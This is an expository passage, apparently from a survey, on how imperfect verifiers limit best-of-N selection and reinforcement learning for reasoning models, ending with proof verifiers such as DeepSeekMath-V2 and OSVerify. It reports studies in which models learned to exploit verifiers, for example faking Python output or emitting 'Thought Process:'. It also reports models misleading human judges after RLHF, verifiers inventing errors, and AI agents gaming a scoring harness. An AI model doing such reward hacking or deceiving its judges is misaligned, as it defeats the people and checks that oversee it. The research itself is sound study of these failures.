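One can't tell from results with few samples which of these verifiers one has. Early gains depend mostly on how well the verifier rejects obviously bad answers, which is measured at the other end of the ROC curve. Dorner and colleagues proved that any pattern of accuracy with few samples is compatible with eventual accuracy of zero or 100%. If the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as the threshold loosens, more samples can't reduce accuracy, but accuracy may still level off at any point.

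Dorner and colleagues checked the theory with small Qwen and Llama models, drawing 1,000 answers to each of a few school mathematics questions. On one question, the accuracy of best-of-N was almost the same with different verifiers up to three samples, then diverged. Across all the questions, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters also performed alike until more samples were drawn. A developer who compares two verifiers on a few samples could easily pick the wrong one for a large search. The researchers suggest that the same limit may apply to a generator trained on the verifier's verdicts.

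Iyengar's data include a case of each kind. Both use a score that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when AI judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the top-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, which was worse than a single call to a judge.

### The gap on MATH

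The best-known measurement of how much accuracy selection can lose comes from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 128 MATH problems 10,000 times each. At least one answer was correct for 98% of the problems. The paper compared three ways of choosing an answer: majority voting, which submits the most common final answer, and two methods that use a reward model. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the largest improvement by any of the three was from 40.5% to 41.4%. In Iyengar's analysis of the same samples, majority voting stayed near 43%.

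The accuracy of voting levels off because extra samples don't change which answer is most common. If the model gets a problem right 1% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 30% of the time, drawing more samples only makes that wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

The 98% somewhat overstates what a perfect verifier could recover, because it counts any sample with the right final answer, and with 10,000 attempts, some can be right by luck. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that was right 0.27% of the time, still produced a correct final answer to 57% of the problems in 10,000 tries. But Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to an easier set of problems and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them, so a better verifier would have had soundly reasoned solutions to recognise.

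With automatic tests, the same approach looked far more successful. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, another model's success rate rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. But the same tests both selected and scored the repairs, so any wrong repair that passed counted toward the 56%. Stroebl and colleagues warn that this kind of evaluation can't detect false positives.

### Asking the judge again

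An AI judge may accept an answer on one call and reject it on the next. Asking several times and taking the majority verdict helps if the errors are random, but it can also make selection worse.

Suppose each answer has its own probability q of fooling or convincing the judge on a single call. A majority of many calls accepts nearly every answer with q above one half and rejects nearly every answer with q below it. Let T_k and F_k be the rates at which a majority of k calls accepts correct and wrong answers. The precision ceiling becomes

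pT_k / (pT_k + (1 − p)F_k),

and Iyengar proved that k calls lower it, compared with one call, exactly when

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1.

In words, repeated calls do harm when they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

Iyengar gives an example with p = 0.4. The judge always accepts 90% of correct answers and never accepts the other 10%, so repeated calls don't change the result for correct answers. Of the wrong answers, 60% fool the judge on 75% of calls, and the rest do so on 5%. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a majority vote over very many calls accepts 60%, so the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If the judge instead accepted each correct answer on 60% of calls, the majority vote would accept all of them, and the ceiling would rise from 46% to 53% even though the vote also accepts more wrong answers.

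Both outcomes occur with real judges. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language models, picking one at random for each call, and compared one call with a majority of nine:

| | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Problems where the ceiling moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 5.2% more often | 2.6% more often | fell on 61% |
| GPQA | 25% less often | 7% more often | rose on 86% |

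On MATH-500 the harm was slight. Overall success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, so the money spent on the eight extra calls was mostly wasted. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and averaging doesn't remove mistakes that judges share. On GPQA the extra calls added 1.2 points with four samples per question and 4.8 points with 64.

Repeated calls to one judge have a similar limitation. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that voting among a judge's verdicts mainly reduced random variation between calls. It helped more on coding tasks, where verdicts were unstable, than on research reports. To find out which case applies, a team can run the judge several times on a few dozen problems with known answers and compare the two ratios.

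## What does training against an imperfect verifier teach a model?

When a verifier only selects among finished answers, its mistakes make some results worse but don't change the generator. In training, its verdicts also change what the generator writes next, so a mistake can become more common or disappear. Which happens depends largely on whether the generator can learn to cause the mistake.

### Random errors and the sign of J

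Suppose first that a verifier's errors are random, so that it accepts every correct answer with the same probability t and every wrong answer with the same probability f. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* that when GRPO, the training method described in the first section, uses such a verifier, the direction of learning depends on the sign of Youden's index, J = t − f.

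Take one problem, and let w be the share of the model's attempts that are wrong. The share of all attempts that the verifier accepts is

s = t(1 − w) + fw = t − Jw.

In a large group of attempts, s is the mean reward, and the standard deviation is σ = √(s(1 − s)). The average advantage is therefore

(t − s)/σ = Jw/σ for a correct attempt, and

(f − s)/σ = −J(1 − w)/σ for a wrong one.

The gap between the two is J/σ. If J is positive, correct attempts become more probable on average and wrong ones less probable, even though the verifier misjudges many individual attempts. If J is zero, both averages are zero and the model learns nothing. If J is negative, the signs swap and wrong answers come to dominate.

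To find the speed of learning, Rad and colleagues let a single number z control the model's choice between right and wrong, with w = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An average GRPO step changes z in proportion to −w(1 − w)J/σ. The factor w(1 − w) is there because the model learns by comparing right attempts with wrong ones, so it has to produce both. A small change in z then changes w by w(1 − w) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

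rate of change of w = −η(J/σ)w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

Suppose the verifier from the previous section, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, grades a model that is right 10% of the time. Then J = 0.8, s = 0.18 and σ is about 0.38. Correct attempts have an average advantage of +1.87, and wrong ones have −0.21. The share of wrong answers falls at a rate of about 0.017η, compared with 0.027η for a perfect verifier. With the same imperfect verifier, it falls about six times as fast when the model is right half the time.

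Selecting among this model's answers with the same verifier can reach at most 50% precision. Training against the verifier can in theory approach 100%, because each step increases the model's share of correct answers and the next step starts from that higher share.

If the verifier instead accepts 50% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, J is −0.1. The same model's correct attempts then have an average advantage of −0.18 and its wrong ones +0.02, so the model gradually stops giving correct answers.

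Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to write Python programs. They treated unit test results as correct and randomly flipped some of them. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
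| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the theory in every row. A verifier only slightly worse than a coin toss almost destroyed the model's ability. The theory also predicts that noise with a positive J slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. The experiment can't confirm this because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind.

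The two rows with J = 0.3 show that false positives did more harm than false negatives in this test. This may be because, at the model's starting accuracy, σ is about 0.19 for the verifier that wrongly rejects and 0.44 for the one that wrongly accepts, so under the formula the first pushes the model more than twice as strongly.

### What the theory assumes

The model must already give a correct answer sometimes. If w is 1, the formula gives a rate of zero, and no verifier can help because the model produces no correct answers to reward.

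The result also assumes no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Developers often add one, known as a KL penalty, to keep training stable. With the penalty, the trained model still gives a mixture of right and wrong answers. If J is positive, this mixture is better than the starting model's, but a noisier verifier can make the final model worse as well as slow its training.

Finally, the verifier's errors must depend only on whether the answer is correct, not on what it says. Few real verifiers meet this condition. For example, answer matching and test suites tend to misjudge the same kinds of answer repeatedly.

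### How much random error is tolerable?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye's *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and scored it by the share of unit tests its programs passed. In one set of runs, they picked groups of attempts at random and reversed every verdict in them. The average score was within one percentage point of the score from error-free training when 20% of groups were reversed, and about two points lower when 30% were. The study used only 90 test problems and a handful of runs, so the true losses could be a few points larger.

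Reversing a whole group does limited damage because it reverses every advantage in the group. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times its usual size. Errors on individual attempts change how attempts rank within a group. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.891 with whole groups reversed and 0.864 with single attempts reversed, compared with 0.900 without errors.

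Other models tolerate fewer reward errors. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed, although J was still 0.4. In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, close to the 75.9% it reached without errors.

Some of the Qwen results may have little to do with the verifier. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero, so the theory predicts no learning. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. It could reconstruct the rest of more than half the problems from the first 60% of their text, whereas a Llama model could do so for 4%. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Because 44 of the 46 training studies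 in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model, the evidence that noise does little harm is weaker than the number of studies suggests.

### Errors that a model can exploit

An exploitable error is a false positive that the generator can learn to trigger at will. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such errors by planting them in an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table shows the share of problems two models answered correctly after training.

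| What the verifier got wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepted answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
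| Accepted any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

In the last three rows the verifier still accepted every correct answer, so J never fell below zero. According to the theory of random errors, accuracy could have stopped rising but shouldn't have fallen, yet with the "python" rule it fell almost to zero.

The two words had different effects because of what usually came with them. With one rule, the models learned to begin with "Certainly!" and then do the sum properly. Soon nearly every attempt passed, right or wrong, so the attempts in a group no longer differed in reward and learning stopped. With the other rule, the models wrote a few lines resembling Python and then made up the output, giving −33.05 for the sum above instead of 79.637. These answers always passed, while answers worked out by hand passed only if they were right, so training favored the fake code and the made-up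 number that came with it.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to answers containing the trigger. A negative value means that those answers tend to be worse than the rest. The researchers then trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger and a verifier that accepted any answer containing it.

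Rewarding a phrase that tended to appear in better-than-average answers usually made accuracy level off. When the phrase tended to appear in worse answers, the outcome depended on how common it was at the start of training. "Reason step by" initially appeared in 12.8% of answers, and rewarding it left the model repeating its instructions, with an accuracy of 2%. "Let me verify" was associated with equally bad answers but initially appeared in only 5.9% of all answers. The model stopped using that phrase before it could benefit from the reward, and accuracy reached 89%.

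This makes the damage hard to predict from the verifier's error rate. In one test, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer instead of both. It made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained models ended up worse, probably because they learned to guess consistently too high or too low. How reliably an exploit works also matters, since the models didn't exploit "python" when it worked only half the time.

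A model can also learn to avoid a verifier's false negatives, usually with less harm. Egashira and colleagues had a verifier reject every answer in English, which at first included nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned arithmetic, though late.

Models also exploit verifier errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against an AI judge that tended to favor phrases that sound like the start of careful reasoning. By the end, 94% of the model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". Against another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Retraining that judge on the known tricks sharply reduced its false positives, but a new search found other tricks that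 fooled the retrained judges 9–31% of the time.

### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

Gupta and Joshi argue that two 2026 papers whose titles seem to contradict each other studied different errors. Plesner and colleagues, whose title calls an imperfect verifier "good enough", mostly reversed verdicts at random. Zhu and Kang, whose title calls noisy data "destructive", replaced correct entries in the answer key with wrong answers that the model had given.

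A wrong key of this kind is worse than a random error because it always rewards the same wrong answer, which the model already tends to give. But learning that answer doesn't give the model a trick it can use on other problems, so the harm grows gradually with the number of wrong entries. The average loss across five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points with 10% of the key wrong and 9.8 points with all of it wrong.

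Overall, the survey concludes that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors tied to particular problems gradually reduce accuracy. Exploitable errors can stop or reverse learning, even if they are rare at first. These differences explain most of the disagreement, but not why the Llama model collapsed under random errors.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with AI judges, whose errors nobody had designed. Each judge read a program and predicted which tests it would pass. Qwen3 8B scored 0.487 before training. Its best score was 0.900 when trained with real tests and 0.871 when trained with a judge of 30 billion parameters. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, its score peaked early at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the reward from the judge kept rising.

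Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. There was only one run with each judge, and each judged a different model's output as training went on, so the experiment doesn't show exactly which weakness caused the gap. The fall in the score is consistent with the model having found a trick, but doesn't prove it.

Researchers call this pattern overoptimisation. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the standard measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the original's score rose and then fell. A reward model that is accurate about ordinary answers can be wrong about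 the unusual answers it scores highest.

### When people are the verifier

People also accept wrong answers, and training on their approval could teach a model to take advantage of this. The best-known evidence is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In another, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the models with rewards meant to imitate human judgement, then gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a story and ten to judge a program.

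Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their work more often. On the same questions, people accepted 41.0% of the untrained model's wrong answers about stories and 65.1% of the trained model's. With a reward model based on general preferences, the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models invented more convincing quotations and statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the human judges thought to write.

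*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later article in ICLR Blogposts, tried to repeat part of this work and found serious problems with it. The reward models never saw the story, and the model in training saw such a short extract that about 87% of questions couldn't be answered from it. With so little to go on, it could only learn to sound right. The critics gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. They tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human judges.

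Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they had left out the story on purpose because people with limited time can't check a long text either. This is a reasonable point about the reward model, since the mathematician with an hour to check a twenty-page proof is in much the same position. But it doesn't justify hiding the story from the model being trained, because the generators that people most need help with can often find the right answer.

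The critics accept that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people, and they say this has happened in real products. Their result casts doubt on how large the effect is in ordinary training. It also suggests that training is less likely to teach a model to mislead when honest work is a practical way to earn the reward. Honest work is least likely to be practical on hard problems, which is one reason researchers are interested in protecting the judge, for example with an opposing debater who points out flaws.

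### Can a model become better than its verifier?

A model can learn to be better than the verifier that judges it. The calculation above shows that a verifier that makes random errors 10% of the time can in theory train a model that is almost never wrong. Work on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, also provides direct evidence.

Burns and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), used this as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, which is far weaker, and compared it with GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

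(student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60% and correct labels would bring the student to 90%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half the gap. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of this gap. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions. It did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which is what a reward model does.

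The student can do better than its teacher because it already knows things that the teacher doesn't, an explanation given in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). The labels then mainly show the student which task to do. Mistakes with no pattern are hard to learn, so the student tends to ignore them, but it may pick up mistakes that follow a pattern. In some of the 2023 experiments, the student did learn to imitate its weak teacher. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) takes this failure as a starting point for its theory.

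Later methods recover more of the gap, at least in small experiments. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains the student only on the labels that seem most trustworthy, then uses it as the teacher of a larger model, and reports gains that accumulate from one model to the next. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and the task was again to predict preferences between chatbot answers. The agents recovered 97% of the gap in five days, compared with 23% for two researchers who had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods.

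That figure should be treated with caution, because the agents could submit results for scoring as often as they liked and looked for ways to raise the score without solving the problem, such as trying many random seeds and keeping the one that scored highest. When the team tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the model improved by half a point, which was within the noise.

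Weak-to-strong experiments also leave out the main danger in reinforcement learning, which is that the generator can find answers the verifier wrongly accepts. In these experiments, the teacher labels a fixed set of examples before training begins, so the student can't search for such answers. In reinforcement learning, the verifier judges new answers throughout training, and the generator learns to produce more of what passes. In either case, the trained model can become more capable than the weak model that supervises it, but the weak model's systematic mistakes do more harm when the generator can find them.

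### What verifier quality limits

A verifier limits which differences between answers the reward can teach. It doesn't need to be able to solve the problems itself. For example, a program that can only check Sudokus can train a model to solve them. But if some kind of wrong answer passes as reliably as a correct one, the reward doesn't favor the correct one. The generator may still prefer the correct answer because of what it learned earlier, as in the weak-to-strong experiments, but it may also drift toward whichever is easier to write.

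A verifier's average accuracy is only a rough guide to how training against it will affect a model. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training against judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse, while judges with 92% or more improved it. In another, replacing a rule-based checker with a far more accurate one improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. A developer can learn more by measuring the verifier's errors on the generator's outputs throughout training, and by using occasional trusted checks to look for answers whose reward is rising but whose quality is not.

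Suppose an AI judge is right about 95% of existing proofs but tends to accept the words "by a standard argument" in place of a difficult step. Human authors mostly use the phrase when the argument is standard, so the weakness hardly affects the judge's accuracy on their work. Training a generator against this judge would reward it for using the phrase wherever a proof is hardest, and the judge's accuracy on existing proofs would not predict this.

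## How is a verifier built for reasoning that has no answer key?

An answer key can't show whether the reasoning behind a right answer is sound, and it can't check a proof at all. Training on answer keys also does little to teach a model to judge proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observed that models trained this way often call a proof valid even when it has obvious logical flaws.

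A verifier for proofs has to check the argument, and its developers need a way to reward it for checking well. They have tried grading single steps, whole proofs, the verifier's own criticisms and individual alleged errors.

### Grading each step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) compared feedback on the final result with feedback on every step. At first, people supplied all the step labels, about 800,000 of them. Step-by-step feedback worked significantly better, and the model trained with it solved 78% of a representative sample of MATH problems. Current models score far higher, but the study made process reward models a standard tool.

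Because human labels are expensive, later projects automated the labeling, as *MM-PRM* (2025) describes. A model continues a solution many times from a given step, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer becomes the step's score. If 14 of 16 continuations succeed after step 5 but only 2 of 16 succeed after step 6, step 6 probably contains a mistake. The method needs an answer key to tell which continuations succeeded, so it can't label the steps of a proof. It can also give a wrong step a high score if the model usually recovers from the mistake.

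*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that most existing process reward models failed to carry over to problems harder than the standard school and competition sets, and did worse than language models simply asked to criticise a solution. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a generator trained directly on step scores can exploit quirks in the scoring model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly argues that a learned judge of steps can be gamed in the same way as a learned judge of answers.

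### Teaching a verifier to grade proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, learned from grades for whole proofs. Its developers collected 17,503 problems that ask for proofs, mostly from mathematics olympiads and similar contests. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs, revising each one several times, and mathematicians graded a random sample of them:

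- 1 for a complete proof that justifies every step,
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details,
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes a summary of any errors it finds, and then gives its own grade. If the expert's grade is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert graded 0 earns half the reward. One that gives it a 1 earns nothing.

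This formula leaves out the summary of errors. Suppose an expert gave a proof a score of 0 because of a false lemma on page 13. A verifier that also gives it 0, but reports a nonexistent mistake on page 2, earns the full reward. A mathematician who relied on its summary would check the wrong page. Shao and colleagues recognised that their first verifier could earn the full reward while inventing errors.

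In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem with a simpler reward, based only on whether the verifier correctly judged a proof right or wrong. Guessing earns that reward half the time, so training can reinforce bad habits that happen to precede a right guess. Their verifiers also accepted proofs too readily at first. Acceptances were shorter than rejections, which have to explain what is wrong, and the usual GRPO weighting reinforces each word of a successful response more strongly when the response is short. Yang and colleagues changed the weighting and added a second model that cancels the reward for repetitive text or abrupt, unsupported verdicts. On 238 human-labelled proofs, training raised their largest verifier's accuracy from 72.5% to 82.4%. But the second model checks only the quality of the writing, so a fluent account of an imaginary error still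 earns the reward if the verdict is correct.

### Meta-verification

DeepSeek's remedy was meta-verification, which means checking whether the errors that a verifier reports are real and justify its grade. Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and the developers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. They then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade:

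R_V = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta.

The verifier now receives little or no reward for an analysis that gives a proof the right grade by citing an error the proof doesn't contain. On proofs held back from training, the average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grades stayed the same.

Both of those quality figures came from the meta-verifier. Training had rewarded the verifier for scoring well with that same model, so some rise would be expected even if the analyses had improved in no other way. New human grades would have been stronger evidence. By these measurements, meta-verification improved the stated reasons for verdicts but left the accuracy of the verdicts unchanged. Better reasons still help a person who has to decide where to look for errors.

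### Labelling without people

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler, and experts needed longer to grade each new proof. The developers first gave the experts lists of possible errors from the verifier. Then they automated the grading altogether:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of the same proof.
2. Whenever an analysis reports an error, the meta-verifier assesses the report several times, and the majority decides whether it stands.
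3. The program looks at the analyses that gave the lowest grade. If enough of them stand, the proof receives that grade.
4. If no reported error stands, the proof receives a 1. The program discards unclear cases or sends them to an expert.

The procedure relies on two observations. Running more analyses makes it more likely that at least one finds a real error, and confirming a reported error is easier than finding it. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say these labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure.

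Extra analyses, like repeated calls to a judge, can't help with an error that the model never finds. Here the missed error also affects the next verifier, because the program labels the flawed proof correct and trains that verifier to accept it.

Yang and colleagues measured the quality of their labels. Three models gave five verdicts on each proof, and only proofs with a unanimous verdict stayed in the data, which removed many of the proofs that are hardest for models to judge. People then checked samples from 30 groups of proofs, each with its own source, method and author model, and dropped the 12 groups where they disagreed with the models too often. In the remaining groups, people agreed with 94.3% of the labels they checked, so about one in 18 was still wrong in their judgment. The audit took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 for labelling all 20,904 training examples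 by hand.

### Training the generator to grade itself

DeepSeek then used the verifier's grades as the reward for a generator. When the developers asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded honest self-assessment as well:

R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z).

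R_Y is the verifier's grade for the proof. R_Z is high if the generator's grade for its own proof matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier accepts the reasons given for it. A generator that writes a worthless proof can earn 0.24 by grading it as worthless, but earns nothing if it grades it as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the generator does best by finding and repairing as many errors as possible before answering. A wrong proof also earns 1 if the verifier gives it a perfect grade and the generator does the same with convincing reasons.

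On hard competition problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and rewrote the best of them for up to 16 rounds. It stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

| Problems | Result | Who graded the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
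| Putnam 2024, a US undergraduate competition | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | Experts |
| 91 in-house problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek's own verifier |
| IMO Shortlist 2024, 31 problems | Higher scores with repeated revision | DeepSeek's own verifier |

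The last two rows are much weaker evidence than the others because DeepSeek had trained its own generator, but not GPT-5 or Gemini, to satisfy the verifier that did the grading. The first three rows also provide evidence about the verifier. Every proof that experts judged fully correct had passed all 64 checks, and on the remaining problems the model usually identified real gaps in its own work. These three rows cover only 24 problems, all from competitions with known solutions.

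### OSVerify: finding errors and confirming them

OSVerify, released in October 2026, is meant to reduce the number of proofs experts have to read without rejecting the rare correct one. Nie and colleagues therefore first set a limit on its false negative rate, such as 5%.

The first component, the proposer, reads the whole proof, then splits it into two parts and usually splits each of those in two again. It looks for possible errors in every part with the full proof as context, because a correct passage can look wrong in isolation. The second component, the validator, takes one proposed error at a time and votes 16 times on whether it is real and serious. The proof's score is the highest share of yes votes that any single error receives, and OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold. The proposer can therefore raise many false alarms, as long as the validator dismisses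 them.

Nie and colleagues tested whether judging an alleged error is easier than judging a whole proof. They used AUROC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that a score ranks a random bad item as worse than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5. On a set of research problems, the open model gpt-oss-120b reached 0.68 for whole proofs and 0.90 for alleged errors. The two figures are not directly comparable, because people labelled the proofs, whereas another model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which alleged errors were real. Some of the alleged errors may also have been easy to dismiss.

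A fairer test is how many wrong proofs the complete system rejects. The table shows this for gpt-oss-120b when the system rejects at most 5% of valid proofs. Voting means having the model judge the whole proof 16 times and rejecting the proof if the share of rejections reaches a set threshold.

| Set of proofs | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
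| Hard2Verify, competition problems | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof, research problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, OSVerify sent experts 46% fewer wrong solutions than voting did, and 57% fewer when it used the trained validator. More votes didn't close the gap; on the Putnam proofs, the rejection rate stayed at about 40% when the number of votes rose from 16 to 64.

Training the validator required reference answers, but using it does not. During training, any error reported in a valid proof counted as a false alarm. An error reported in a wrong proof counted as real only if the untrained validator, given the reference answer, confirmed it in at least three of five attempts.

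The 5% limit is imprecise because the three sets are small. They contain 50, 37 and 35 valid proofs, so a verifier can wrongly reject only one or two in each. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same proofs they tested on. In a separate check, they set the threshold on 100 other valid Putnam solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 wrong proofs and 2 of the 50 valid ones, while voting could stay within the limit only by rejecting nothing. OSVerify therefore kept its advantage on competition problems, but the researchers did no such check on research problems, which are the intended use.

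### The cost of expert review

Nie and colleagues also give a formula for the number of proofs an expert must read to find one valid result. In the notation of the precision ceiling, p is the share of candidates that are valid, t the share of valid ones that pass and f the share of wrong ones that pass. The expert reads every candidate that passes, so the number of reviews per valid result is

C = (tp + f(1 − p)) / (tp) = 1 + f(1 − p)/(tp).

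This is the precision ceiling turned upside down. A ceiling of 5% means 20 reviews per valid result.

Suppose 1% of candidate proofs are valid and the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of those. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 are valid and 95 of them pass. If the verifier rejects 80% of the 9,900 invalid proofs, the other 1,980 also pass, so an expert reads 2,075 proofs to find 95 valid ones, or about 22 per valid proof. That falls to about 11 if the verifier rejects 90% of the invalid proofs, and to about 2 if it rejects 99%. Without a verifier, the expert would read 100 proofs for each valid one.

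If 1% of candidates are again valid, the rejection rates for First Proof in the table imply about 68 reviews per valid result with voting, 45 with OSVerify and 40 with the trained version. This is a large reduction, but even 40 reviews would take most of a year at one week each. The formula also assumes that all reviews take equally long, but the wrong proofs that get past a verifier may well take an expert the longest to refute.

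The formula leaves out valid results that the verifier rejects. If a verifier passed half as many valid proofs and half as many wrong ones, the cost per result would stay the same, but half the discoveries would be lost.

### OSVerify on research papers

To review research papers, the team replaced the weak models used in the experiments with leading ones. OSVerify reviewed 11 OpenAI preprints, each reporting progress on a central problem in its area of mathematics, such as the Kakeya problem in four dimensions or the quantum geometric Langlands programme. It found a non-trivial mistake in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had missed. The main conclusions all held after revision.

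The result is good evidence that OSVerify finds real errors that other models miss. It provides little evidence about false alarms, since all 11 papers contained errors. It also shows that the word "valid" is ambiguous, because a filter for discoveries has to let repairable proofs through, while a referee should send them back. If OSVerify had been filtering these papers and had counted each mistake as serious, an expert would have seen none of the 11, although all of them had correct main results.

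*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes another case, in which OSVerify found a major error in an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture from 2022. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found a second error that broke the proof. A review of this kind takes one to five hours. The people who built OSVerify chose this case, as they did the earlier Manin constant example.

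There is also some evidence that OSVerify is right when it accepts a proof. Working with a system that writes proofs, it passed proofs of three open conjectures related to the Langlands programme, and experts later confirmed them. A verifier's acceptances matter most in long searches of this kind, because agents build on every lemma it passes. In one 20-hour search by another system, Pharos, agents accumulated 273 accepted facts and used four of them in the final proof. If a weak verifier accepts false lemmas, agents can build on them before any person sees the work.

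### Requiring a justification for every step

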